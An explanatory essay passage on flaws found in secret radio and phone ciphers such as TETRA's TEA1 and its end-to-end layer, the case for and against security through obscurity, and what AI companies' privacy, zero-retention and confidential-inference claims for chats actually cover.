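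Experts disagreed about whether the anomaly weakened the cipher. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers, who said it did not but gave no details. An unnamed cryptographer told Zetter that the anomaly "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and expected someone to publish an attack within six months to a year. Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, thought the table was very poorly designed but probably not exploitable.

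In 2024, Leander and eight colleagues, including Alich, carried out the first public in-depth analysis of TEA3 and found a second, more surprising irregularity. TEA3 stores its key in an 80-bit register, which it updates at every step to produce a stream of bytes that depends on the key. A register of that size could run through close to 2<sup>80</sup> states before repeating, but TEA3's register is mathematically equivalent to two 40-bit registers, one feeding into the other, and repeats after roughly 2<sup>40</sup> steps.

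The researchers could not turn this into a practical attack, though at first it looked like a hint of deliberate weakening because 2<sup>40</sup> is within easy reach of a computer. They worked out a method that would recover about three quarters of all keys faster than a generic search, but it needs a starting value of at least 32 bits for each message, and TETRA's has 29. Another approach might take slightly fewer than 2<sup>80</sup> operations, but the attacker would first have to collect about 150 billion gigabytes of the cipher's output. The duplicate entry in the substitution table did not lead to an attack either.

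The study therefore supports the British government's verdict in practice, and gives reasons that other cryptographers can check. It does not establish that TEA3 is a good cipher. Alich and colleagues call several of its design choices unnecessarily weak, and say that the short cycle "certainly does not increase the trust in the cipher". They also do not know why the designers made those choices. TEA6, the successor to TEA3, also has an irregular substitution table, which makes a brute-force search 9 bits easier, but this has no practical importance with a 192-bit key.

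### The end-to-end layer

The TEA ciphers protect a message only between a radio and a base station. TETRA's optional end-to-end encryption adds a second layer that only the receiving radio can remove, so the network cannot decode the speech it carries. End-to-end encryption is often expensive, and its main users are intelligence agencies, special forces and covert police units.

The end-to-end layer became more important in 2023, when both ETSI and Midnight Blue recommended it to users of TEA1. Meijer and colleagues thought it would probably also help against the network-time fault, but warned they could not vouch for its security. There were several incompatible products, and outsiders could rarely obtain one to examine. ETSI's decision to publish did not cover this layer, which was not part of its standard.

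The same three researchers spent about a year examining it themselves, again with money from NLnet and the European Commission. WHY2025's *The WHY, the How, the What. An assessment of TETRA End-to-end* (2025), the programme entry for one of their talks, mentions that somebody scammed them over a Motorola device before they extracted an implementation from a popular Sepura radio. After six months of private disclosure, they presented the results in August 2025 under the name 2TETRA:2BURST. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) lists six flaws, three in the end-to-end layer and three in TETRA itself.

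| Fault | Where | Severity | Advice in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variant reduces 128-bit keys to 56 bits | End-to-end layer | Critical | Switch to a full-strength variant |
| Attackers can replay speech or insert their own | End-to-end layer | Low | Switch to a secure product that outsiders have examined |
| Attackers can replay text messages | End-to-end layer | Low | Switch to a secure product that outsiders have examined |
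| TEA1 uses the same network key as stronger ciphers | TETRA | Critical | Disable TEA1, then change all keys |
| Radios and networks accept forged messages | TETRA | Critical | Add a VPN or similar protection for data |
| ETSI's fix for the network-time fault is ineffective | TETRA | Critical | Install a new fix when it arrives |

The weakened variant uses AES but shortens the 128-bit key to 56 bits before encrypting. Searching 56 bits takes about 17 million times as much work as searching TEA1's 32, so an ordinary laptop cannot do it in a minute. But 56 bits, the key length of the withdrawn DES, gives little protection against a government. A thousand machines that each test a billion keys a second would try every key in less than a day. Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, wrote that these weaknesses "seem to be deliberately implemented backdoors". heise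 online's *Digital public authority radio* attributes the shortened key to export control, as with TEA1, and adds that nobody had made this clear to end customers.

The replay and injection flaws let an attacker without the key play speech into a protected conversation, and listeners cannot tell it from a colleague's voice. The flaws do not reveal what anyone says. The researchers rated the speech attack as low severity, though they warned that it could add to the confusion during a larger attack. Replayed text messages could do more harm where an organisation uses them to control equipment.

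The new flaws in TETRA itself undermined some of the precautions that owners had taken since 2023. Some owners had tried to reduce their dependence on TEA1 by running it alongside TEA3. Because both ciphers used the same network key, an attacker could recover the key through TEA1 and use it to read TEA3 traffic. A5/2 had endangered stronger ciphers in GSM phones in the same way. The researchers also answered Murgatroyd's objection of two years earlier by showing that they could insert commands for industrial equipment into a TETRA network, even one that used authentication and encryption.

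### Who wrote the layer, and who uses the weak version

TCCA's security and fraud prevention group designed the end-to-end layer and issues recommendations that manufacturers follow to varying degrees. TCCA also co-signed the 2023 statement, which recommended end-to-end encryption as a remedy for TEA1 but did not mention that some versions of end-to-end encryption had shortened keys.

In 2025, ETSI distanced itself from the end-to-end encryption layer, saying that it is not part of the ETSI standard and that buyers are free to choose another, according to The Hacker News. Murgatroyd, by then the committee's former chair, said that the supplier and the customer choose the algorithm and key, and that ETSI does not know which key lengths are in use. This is an accurate account of who is responsible for what. But heise online points out that ETSI had recommended the TCCA design and that it is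 widely used, so a buyer who followed ETSI's advice in 2023 could have ended up with 56-bit encryption.

It is unknown how many organisations use the 56-bit variant, and there is no public list of them. Heise online reports that many governments may have spent millions on these radios without knowing about the lower level of security. The researchers examined only Sepura's product. They believe that Sepura followed TCCA's recommendations closely, which makes it likely that other products have the same or similar flaws, but they have not confirmed this. They advised everyone who uses TETRA's end-to-end encryption, from any manufacturer, to check which variant they have. The forged-message flaw, by contrast, affects every TETRA network.

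### Fixes since 2025

In August 2025 none of the six flaws had a patch, and The Hacker News reported that only the ineffective fix for the network-time fault would get one. Murgatroyd had called that fault "fully mitigated" in 2023, meaning that ETSI had amended the standard, though he acknowledged that customers had not yet benefited. For the other five flaws, owners had to change their settings or equipment themselves. Some of the advice was hard to follow, since an owner who wanted an end-to-end product that outsiders had examined would have struggled to find one because researchers could rarely obtain them.

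The researchers had also found three flaws in the Sepura radios themselves, which anyone with brief physical access could exploit. Sepura planned to fix two of them in the third quarter of 2025. The third lets an attacker copy almost all the encryption keys from a radio, and Sepura cannot fix it because it results from how the device is built.

The researchers were still presenting these findings in June 2026. The announcement of their talk, OrangeCon's *2 Cops 2 Broadcasting* (2026), describes the 56-bit variant and the voice and text flaws but mentions no new repairs. It is unclear how many radios had received the promised patches by late 2026. Patches would not help owners of the 56-bit variant, who have to find out that they have it and switch to a different one.

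## Does the radio record justify distrust of secret designs?

The phone and TETRA cases suggest a rule for buyers: give little credit to a security claim about a secret design until outsiders have examined it. The argument for the rule runs as follows:

1. Determined attackers will eventually learn the design.
2. Outsiders find flaws that insiders have missed or may not mention.
3. Publishing a design helps defenders more than attackers.
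4. Therefore, a security assurance that no outsider has examined deserves little weight.

All three premises have serious critics. The weakest is that publication favours defenders, but the conclusion does not depend on it.

### ETSI's defence of secrecy

Brian Murgatroyd defended secrecy in his 2023 interview with Zetter, a few months before his committee agreed to publish the TETRA ciphers. His main reason was that governments had recommended it, because "some of the algorithms involve critical national security, in terms of public safety". ETSI's board had accepted that reason when it set up the group that designed the newer ciphers. He also pointed to TETRA's 25 years of service without a known attack, and said that public algorithms also weaken with age. Users who needed high security were supposed to take extra measures anyway, he said, and in Britain they added end-to-end encryption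 on top of TEA2.

Zetter objected that TETRA owed its reputation to obscurity and that nobody had been able to verify it. Murgatroyd replied that obscurity is "also a way of maintaining security".

Some of this defence is weak. Murgatroyd conceded that an intelligence agency would not tell ETSI if it was exploiting TETRA, so the clean record is weak evidence. He also said that ETSI could publish the algorithms without government permission, but when Zetter asked why it didn't, he said he did not know. The governments' reasons may have been good, but customers could not assess them, and governments that advise on encryption also eavesdrop. Murgatroyd's remark about obscurity is harder to dismiss, because a secret design is one more obstacle for an attacker, and armies have long relied on such obstacles.

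### How long a design stays secret

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy and cryptographers distrust it. He compared two ways to defend a house. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who gets past it knows where it is and can tell others, while a high wall works even though everyone can see it.

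Secrecy therefore protects best when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it and cannot share what they learn. Attackers on a cipher, by contrast, can work on the same intercepted message as often as they like, at little cost and without danger, and then post their method online. The same is true of any product that people can buy, since someone who ruins one copy while taking it apart can get another.

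Swire allowed for exceptions. A burglar can rob a house without discovering its hidden camera, so the camera's location may stay secret through many attacks. A defender can also fill in old pits and dig new ones between attacks. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire on a university blog, accepts that everyone has to keep some secrets and discusses which ones are safe to rely on. A navy has to hide a troopship's route because it cannot encrypt the ship. Cryptographers can instead rely on a randomly chosen key, because they can calculate how much work it will take to guess, whereas nobody can calculate how long a design will stay secret.

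The phone and radio ciphers were publicly exposed between six years (A5/2) and about 26 years (TEA1) after their introduction. The Bochum team had TEA1 before Midnight Blue published it, and attackers may also have known the designs before the public did.

An eavesdropper can save recordings until a secret design gets out. Users will not know when that happens, so they will go on speaking as if they were still protected. A defender of secrecy could argue that ten or twenty years is long enough, since most police conversations lose their value within days, but both risks would remain.

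Exposure is not certain either. Skipjack, which came in tamper-resistant chips, stayed secret for five years until the US government released it. A system that runs only on its owner's computers may stay secret even longer, because outsiders have no chip to open. "Attackers will learn the design" is therefore safer as a planning assumption than as a prediction about every system.

### Skipjack, Clipper and the value of outsiders

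Outsiders found both kinds of flaw in TETRA. Murgatroyd said Midnight Blue showed ETSI three vulnerabilities it had not really been aware of. Insiders did know about TEA1's short key, but confidentiality agreements kept them from disclosing it.

Skipjack is a harder case because its insiders worked so thoroughly. Brickell and colleagues reported that dozens of NSA evaluators were assigned to break the cipher, and many spent at least a full year on it. In response, the designers removed even properties that only resembled known weaknesses. After the release, outside cryptographers had years to look for weaknesses the NSA had missed. In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) showed how to recover the key of a version with 31 of the 32 rounds faster than by trying every key. One round is a small margin, but the attack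 did not extend to the full cipher, so the NSA's evaluators and the five outside reviewers had been right about it.

So insiders can evaluate a secret cipher properly if their job is to break it. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson observes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that testing works much better when the testers are hostile, and that evaluators paid by the vendor often find far less than the people who attack a product after its release. When a broadcaster encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the system. The NSA produced similar hostility among its own staff. The five organisations that evaluated A5/2 for ETSI either lacked that hostility or omitted their findings from the published report.

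The NSA had designed Skipjack for the Clipper chip, which was meant to give telephone users strong encryption while preserving police wiretaps. The chip sent an encrypted copy of each call's key, which the government could unlock. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless this copy passed a validity check.

Matt Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), he recalls that the NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him samples of a related device and agreed that he could publish his results. The cipher and the details of the key copy were classified, so he could only send data to the device and see how it responded. He found that the validity check was too short to resist guessing. A determined user could get a chip to accept a worthless copy of the key, and then use Skipjack without the police being able to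 decrypt the communications.

In June 1994, NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* emphasised that the flaw affected only police access, not users' privacy, as Blaze had written. His technique took 28 minutes, too long to wait at the start of a phone call. NIST added that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a user who took enough trouble could defeat the police-access feature. If so, insiders had known of a limitation in the feature that justified the scheme, and the public learned about it from an outsider.

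Blaze's discovery did not contradict the five reviewers, because their interim report covered only the Skipjack cipher. They had postponed their verdict on the rest of the Clipper system, including the key copy, so anyone who took their approval of Skipjack as approval of Clipper was relying on a review that had not yet happened.

The NSA also showed that an owner can keep a design secret without suppressing news of its flaws. Zetter proposed to Murgatroyd a similar arrangement, in which independent researchers would examine the algorithms, give ETSI time to make repairs, and then publish their findings but not the algorithms. Murgatroyd saw nothing wrong with it, though he complained that Midnight Blue had released the algorithms as well. It would give customers most of what they need to judge an assurance, but they would still depend on whoever chose the researchers, and other experts could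 not check the results.

### Whether publication favours defenders

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) sorts disclosures into four situations by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publication changes little |
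| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: weigh one against the other | Military: keep secret |

An army can privately tell its units about a weakness and order them to fix it, so publishing the weakness would do little except warn the enemy. Publication is more useful when a product has many unrelated users, nobody can warn them without also alerting attackers, and nobody has the authority to make them install a fix.

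By this test, ETSI had a better case for keeping TEA2 secret than TEA1, because TEA2 had a limited group of licensed users, while TEA1's users were scattered around the world and hard to find. Murgatroyd appealed to national security without distinguishing between the two. This is consistent with Swire's argument in his 2001 draft that monopolists and government agencies have incentives to hide more than is good for society.

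Anderson doubts that openness makes any difference in principle. His argument starts from the result that after *t* hours of testing and repair, a large program still fails at a rate of roughly K/*t*, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the defenders did all their testing with the code, attackers without it would find flaws at a rate of only K/(λ*t*). But if the defenders' testers also lacked the code, their *t* hours achieved only as much as *t*/λ hours of open testing. That leaves λ times as many failures for attackers to find, so their rate returns to K/*t*.

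If λ = 5, K = 1 and the code gets 10,000 hours of testing, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a remaining flaw in open code. With closed code, the same testing is equivalent to 2,000 hours' work, so it leaves flaws that an attacker with the code could find in 2,000 hours. An attacker without the code needs five times as long, which is again 10,000 hours.

Anderson assumes that testers cannot see the product's code because a large commercial program may have dozens of inside testers and tens of thousands of outside ones, who soon do most of the work. This assumption is reasonable for an office program that crashes, but much less so for a cipher, because a radio with a weak cipher works perfectly in daily use. TETRA's customers could use their radios for 25 years without usefully testing TEA1.

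Anderson offers the theorem as a way to find out which real conditions make open or closed systems more secure, not as a claim that the two are always equally secure. The theorem assumes a large number of independent flaws, which testers find at random and the vendor fixes at once. TEA1 had one decisive flaw, which its designers put there on purpose and nobody could repair in the field. The theorem therefore offers little evidence for or against secrecy in such a case.

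One of Anderson's examples could support either side. Banks protect cash-machine PINs with special processors, which had existed for some 20 years while hardly anyone outside the payment industry paid attention to them, although some manuals were online. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. A defender of secrecy can say that obscurity protected the banks for two decades until publication ended it, while a critic can answer that any criminal who had looked would have found the same weaknesses. Who is right depends on whether a criminal had looked before the attacks were published, and only that criminal's circle would know.

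Anderson also reports a troubling argument by Eric Rescorla. If a product has a great many unrelated flaws, fixing one barely makes it harder to attack, but announcing that flaw makes every unpatched copy an easy target. Phones and radios are slow to receive fixes, as A5/2 showed, and TEA1 has no fix. Publishing the details of TEA1 in 2023 surely helped some attackers against networks that could not replace it quickly.

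Rescorla's argument applies less well to ciphers than to large programs. A 32-bit key is by far the easiest part of a well-made radio to attack, so removing it makes a large difference. Even before a repair is available, users who have been warned can add another layer of encryption or stop discussing secrets over the air. The value of publishing depends more on timing. If ETSI had published TEA1 before manufacturers built it into radios, attackers would have had no networks to exploit, and customers could have refused to buy it. Once the radios are in use, whether publication does more good than harm depends on how fast owners can react, so a long private warning like Midnight Blue's makes sense.

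### P25, a published standard that failed its users

Published designs can fail too. AI companies have recently found flaws in public cryptography, and American police radios failed without any flaw in their ciphers. These radios use Project 25 (P25), the American counterpart of TETRA. Work on P25 began in 1989, and the published standard specifies well-known ciphers, including AES.

For *Why (Special Agent) Johnny (Still) Can't Encrypt* (2011), Clark, Goodspeed, Blaze and colleagues listened to federal agents' radio traffic in two American cities over two years, using receivers that hobbyists could buy for about $1,000. They identified 114 frequencies in one city and 109 in the other that agents used for sensitive operations. Agents encrypted most of their traffic, but on every one of these frequencies they sometimes transmitted without encryption.

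From March to May 2011, the researchers picked up sensitive speech that should have been encrypted, averaging 23 minutes a day in each city. The daily amount ranged from less than a minute to several hours. They heard descriptions of undercover agents, identifying details of informants, and plans for arrests.

The failures fell into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, one agent had accidentally switched encryption off while colleagues had it on. In the second, a whole group had it off and believed it was on. In the third, somebody lacked the current key and asked everyone to switch to unencrypted speech. These mistakes went unnoticed because the radios gave little indication of whether encryption was working, and a radio with encryption off could still talk to encrypted ones. Many agencies also changed their keys every week or month, and some users inevitably missed the change.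 Blaze, in *Why (special agent) Johnny (still) Can't Encrypt*, called the belief that regular changes improve security basically erroneous. The radios fell short of Kerckhoffs's sixth requirement, that a system be easy to use.

The researchers recommended setting each channel permanently to encrypted or clear, putting the setting in the channel's name and keeping keys for much longer. Careful practice could reduce clear transmissions. Nextgov's *Encrypted Federal Radios Can Be as Revealing as Police Scanners* (2013) reports that the Postal Inspection Service was the only federal law enforcement agency that almost never transmitted in the clear. But InfoconDB's *It's 2019 and Special Agent Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (2019), the announcement of a follow-up talk, reports that federal systems still carried a lot of sensitive traffic in the clear.

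P25 shows that publishing a design does not make a product safe, but it is not an argument for secrecy. Hiding the ciphers would not have protected the agents, because a listener never had to attack a cipher. The standard itself also had weaknesses. For example, radios sent their identifying numbers unencrypted even when they encrypted the speech, so a listener could track them. Outsiders could study such problems without first breaking into a protected chip, but publication did not lead anyone to fix them before the radios were in wide use.

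### The secret ciphers nobody has opened

Twelve of the secret ciphers used in GSM, GPRS, DECT, satellite phones, TETRA and Clipper are now public, and nine of them proved weak. Of the other three, Skipjack held up, TEA2 has no known weakness of its own, and TEA3 has odd features but no practical attack. This does not mean that three quarters of all secret ciphers are weak.

Researchers study systems that they can obtain and that many people use, and they prefer targets they suspect are weak. They are also more likely to publish a successful attack than months of fruitless work. The record includes hardly any military ciphers. In 2011 Blaze believed that Skipjack was the only NSA cipher of its type ever released to the public. Brickell and colleagues had described it as representative of a family of ciphers suitable for classified information. The other ciphers in that family may be just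 as good, but their owners have no reason to disclose them.

Financial Cryptography (2004) argued that many systems achieve security through obscurity, and that the skill lies in knowing when to break Kerckhoffs's rules. The post did not list these systems, which is understandable because a successful secret is hard to cite, but the omission makes the claim impossible to check.

The count can also understate the problem, because a secret cipher stays on the list of those with no known problem if an intelligence agency breaks it and says nothing. The nine weak ciphers are also not independent pieces of evidence. Most come from European telecom standards of the same period, and export controls shaped several of them, including GEA-1 and TEA1. They are therefore much better evidence about that system of standard-making than about secret designs in general.

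ETSI advertised an 80-bit key for both TEA1 and TEA2, but only TEA2 gave 80 bits of protection. A buyer could not have told them apart by the advertised key length. This comparison avoids the problem of selection because it holds regardless of how many other secret ciphers are sound.

### How much a vendor's word is worth

A vendor's assurance is useful evidence only if vendors with sound systems are more likely to give it than vendors with flawed ones. Suppose 50 of 100 secret systems have a serious flaw, and all 100 vendors call their systems secure. For a buyer who hears this from one of them, the chance of a serious flaw is still 50%.

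Now suppose that reviewers examine every system, catch 80% of the serious flaws and raise no false alarms. They find 40 of the 50 flawed systems and pass the other 60, of which 10 are flawed. If a buyer's system is among those 60, the chance that it has a serious flaw is 10 in 60, or about 17%. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer:

P(flaw | clean review) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

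The result depends on how many flawed systems would produce the same reassuring evidence:

| Evidence | Flawed systems that would still produce it | Chance of a serious flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Praise that every vendor gives | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| A clean review that catches 20% of flaws | 40 of 50 | 44% |
| A claim that half the vendors with flawed systems would not dare to make | 25 of 50 | 33% |
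| A clean review that catches 80% of flaws | 10 of 50 | 17% |

A vendor's statement that its system is secure can therefore be some evidence that it is. If a false statement would expose the company to lawsuits or ruin its reputation, some vendors with flawed systems will avoid making it. This works only if the statement is specific enough that a flaw would make it false. ETSI's "80-bit key" was not specific enough. TEA1's key was 80 bits long, as Murgatroyd told Zetter, but an attacker had to guess only 32 bits.

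The starting figure of 50% is arbitrary, and uncertainty about unopened ciphers affects what it should be. A buyer who trusts the designers might start at 10%. Universal praise would leave the figure at 10%, and the stronger review would lower it to about 2%. Giving an assurance little weight means staying at the starting figure, not assuming that the system is weak. Swire's sequel, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, points out that owners also keep secrets to gain an advantage over competitors, so a company may hide a sound design.

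The percentages apply only to the kinds of flaw that the reviewers looked for. The Skipjack panel's report was a good reason to worry less about the cipher, but not about Clipper's validity check. Likewise, a police chief could not have learned from a review of AES whether agents would notice that their P25 radios had stopped encrypting.

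## What AI companies mean when they call a chat private

ETSI advertised an 80-bit key for TETRA, a claim specific enough for someone to check eventually. AI companies often make the vaguer promise that a chat is "private". Depending on the product, this can mean that eavesdroppers on the network cannot read the chat, that the company deletes it soon afterwards, or only that a stranger who picks up the phone needs a PIN to open it. None of these measures prevents the company from reading what the user types.

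The user's device sends a prompt over the internet to one of the company's servers, which splits it into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model handles. Other machines run the model to compute the answer, a step called inference. The company may then keep the prompt and the answer in the user's chat history, in logs for detecting abuse, or in files that some feature needs.

Ciphers are a smaller worry for AI chats than they were for phones and radios. TLS, which protects web connections, is a published standard that researchers have attacked for decades. Privacy depends more on where the company decrypts the text, who holds the keys and what happens to the copies.

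### Six claims and what each one covers

Encryption in transit scrambles the text on its way to the company, and encryption at rest scrambles the stored copies, usually with keys that the company holds. With customer-held keys, the customer controls access to those copies. Under zero data retention, the company promises to discard prompts and answers after processing a request. In client-side encryption, the user's device encrypts the text before sending it, and the key never leaves the device. A company may also claim to process the text inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor. Motorola's police radios used a TEE to protect their ciphers.

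| Claim | Who is kept out | Who can still read the text | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Eavesdroppers on the network | The company | None needed from the company, since anyone can inspect the connection |
| Encryption at rest | Thieves who take a disk or a raw copy of the data | The company, and anyone who takes over an account or system with access to the keys | An audit of storage and key handling |
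| Customer-held keys | Company staff who look in storage | The customer, and the company's software during processing | A log of every use of the key, and a test in which the customer withdraws it |
| Zero data retention | Anyone who comes looking later, including thieves and courts | The company's systems during processing, and staff where an exception applies | The contract with its exceptions, and an audit of logs and backups |
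| Client-side encryption | The company, as long as it only stores the text | The user, and any machine that has to decrypt the text to answer it | Published app software and independent analysis of it |
| Processing in a TEE | The operator of the machine | The software inside the TEE, and anyone who can defeat the hardware | Remote attestation, and published software to compare it with |

Zero data retention is the hardest of these to confirm from outside, because a single surviving log would disprove it and an auditor would have to search every place where a copy could be. Similarly, a customer who withdraws a key can check that the stored records no longer open, but not that nobody copied the text while it was readable.

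Companies also let customers choose where to store their data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists ten countries and regions, including the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The choice can affect which laws apply to the stored text, but not whether OpenAI can read it.

### Why "end-to-end" fits a chatbot badly

When two friends use Signal or WhatsApp, end-to-end encryption keeps the company from reading their messages. A ChatGPT user, however, is writing to a computer that OpenAI runs, which needs the readable text to answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that a model multiplies numbers taken from the prompt by its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and that this arithmetic requires the actual values.

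In an AI chat, the company is one of the ends, as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* pointed out. The company could call an ordinary web connection between a browser and its server "end-to-end encrypted", and the phrase would be literally true. But users who know the phrase from messaging apps would assume that the company cannot read their chats.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. Servan-Schreiber (2025), in *Encrypted ChatGPT?*, estimated that a chatbot working this way could take hours or days to reply. Servan-Schreiber was writing for Tinfoil, a company that sells a private alternative to ChatGPT, but *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential AI services, also describes cryptographic methods as still impractical at the scale of large language models.

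That leaves the TEE, which confines the company's end of the conversation to one sealed part of a machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare this to an end-to-end encrypted channel between the user and the model. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* objects that the guarantee is weaker, because users must still trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. The objection is a good one, because two friends on Signal each hold the device at their end, whereas a TEE sits in a data centre and runs software that the AI company chose. An accurate label would say that the chat is encrypted between the user's device and a TEE.

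### OpenAI's plans for encrypted chats

In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company was "very serious" about adding encryption to ChatGPT but had no timeline. Axios thought OpenAI would probably start with temporary chats. These stay out of the user's history and OpenAI does not train models on them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days. The rest of ChatGPT would be harder to encrypt because features such as long-term memory need access to earlier conversations. A month later, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that people's AI accounts may be among the most personally sensitive they will ever have.

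OpenAI made a more definite promise that November, while it was resisting a demand from the *New York Times* for 20 million chats. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote that its long-term roadmap included client-side encryption, which would help make conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". He said that automated systems would look for safety problems, and that a small team of human reviewers might see the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life.

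Those two promises are hard to combine. If only the user holds the key, the reviewers can't read the chats unless software on the user's device or inside a TEE sends them the text. OpenAI may intend that, but then the accurate claim would be that nobody at OpenAI can read a chat unless the software flags it, which is a different promise from one that excludes "even OpenAI". Stuckey did not describe the design or give a release date.

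In October 2026 OpenAI introduced Locked Chats, which hide a conversation behind a PIN without encrypting it. The PIN only controls whether the app displays the chat, so it is not a cryptographic key. It helps keep the chat from a relative or a thief who has the unlocked phone, but OpenAI can read a locked chat as easily as any other.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Businesses that connect their own software to a model through an API can get stronger terms than people who use the chat apps. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it does not retain prompts or answers after processing a request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the company's original zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, now called Legacy ZDR, in similar words. But both companies now use "zero data retention" for several arrangements.

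| Arrangement | What happens to prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, default API terms | OpenAI may keep them in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | OpenAI leaves them out of those logs |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Some go, encrypted, into the customer's own storage for automated review |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI keeps them in encrypted logs, which staff do not review unless the law requires it |
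| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag, and staff may read it |
| Anthropic, Legacy ZDR | Anthropic does not store them once it has returned the answer |
| Anthropic, standard terms for its Fable and Mythos models | Anthropic or the cloud provider keeps them for 30 days |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards ZDR | Data for safety monitoring goes to the customer's own storage |

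OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, and to apply Private Retention or Safety Retention instead. It may impose Safety Retention only where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI stores the text on its own infrastructure, so "private" here does not mean that the company keeps no copy.

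Anthropic's zero-retention promise depends on the model. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required business customers to accept 30-day retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's offer. The rule still covers every later Fable and Mythos model. Unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception, a company with Legacy ZDR must turn on 30-day retention in a separate workspace and use the models there. Eligible organisations can avoid this requirement through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September 2026. Anthropic's documentation explains that "not stored" under this option means not stored by Anthropic.

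Both companies keep some data even from customers who have zero retention. Each lists features that the arrangement doesn't cover, such as file uploads, and keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its API to block such features, so a programmer who adds file uploads to a product could move a company's data outside the arrangement without seeing an error message. OpenAI may also store some of the model's intermediate results, encrypted, for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests that begin the same way. If its scanner flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

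People who use the consumer apps get none of this. Zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic also excludes its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, and even the ordinary chat interface of Claude Enterprise.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 as a way to look for misuse without keeping customers' text. OpenAI's existing checks judged each request separately, but some dangerous projects can be detected only across many requests, for example when somebody disguises an attack as a series of routine research questions. A system has to retain some information from earlier requests to detect such a pattern, which zero retention seems to forbid.

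OpenAI's solution is to make the customer store the records. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's implementation guide, makes it possible to follow a request through the system:

1. A safety classifier refers the request for review, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner.
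3. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the record, but no copy.
4. Automated software looks for patterns across related records. If it finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert.
5. The customer receives the full alert, and can choose to show OpenAI the text in order to appeal.

If the customer also manages its own key, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. This is an improvement on ordinary logs, because a thief or a curious employee at OpenAI would find no stored text to read. But a customer that chose "zero data retention" now has to protect up to a month of sensitive conversations in its own storage, including some that the system picked only as samples.

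OpenAI's promise also covers only its personnel, who it says cannot see the content. Its software still reads every prompt, first to answer it and then to check it. A customer can inspect the records in its own storage, the log for its key and the alerts it receives, but these don't show whether the review software sends OpenAI more than a category and a severity.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. The Next Web observed that until it appeared, nobody outside OpenAI could examine the claim that the system finds patterns without anyone at the company reading the text. OpenAI began releasing the system to customers in phases on 22 September. The white paper now exists, and OpenAI's API documentation cites the paper's Appendix A for details of Private Retention, the variant in which OpenAI stores the logs.

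A white paper gives reviewers a design to criticise, which is more than ETSI offered for TEA1. But it cannot show that OpenAI runs the software the paper describes. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research argued in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the architecture is entirely feasible and the difficulty lies in verifying it.

### Processing that the company cannot see

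Of the six claims, only processing in a TEE is meant to prevent the company from accessing the text while its model is working on it. Apple, Google and Meta already run such services, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Anthropic and OpenAI are at earlier stages.

Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company, set out principles for confidential inference systems in a 2025 report. In the accompanying post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic calls the work an early sketch and says it is too soon to predict what features might come of it. Anthropic still does not list confidential inference among the data arrangements for its API.

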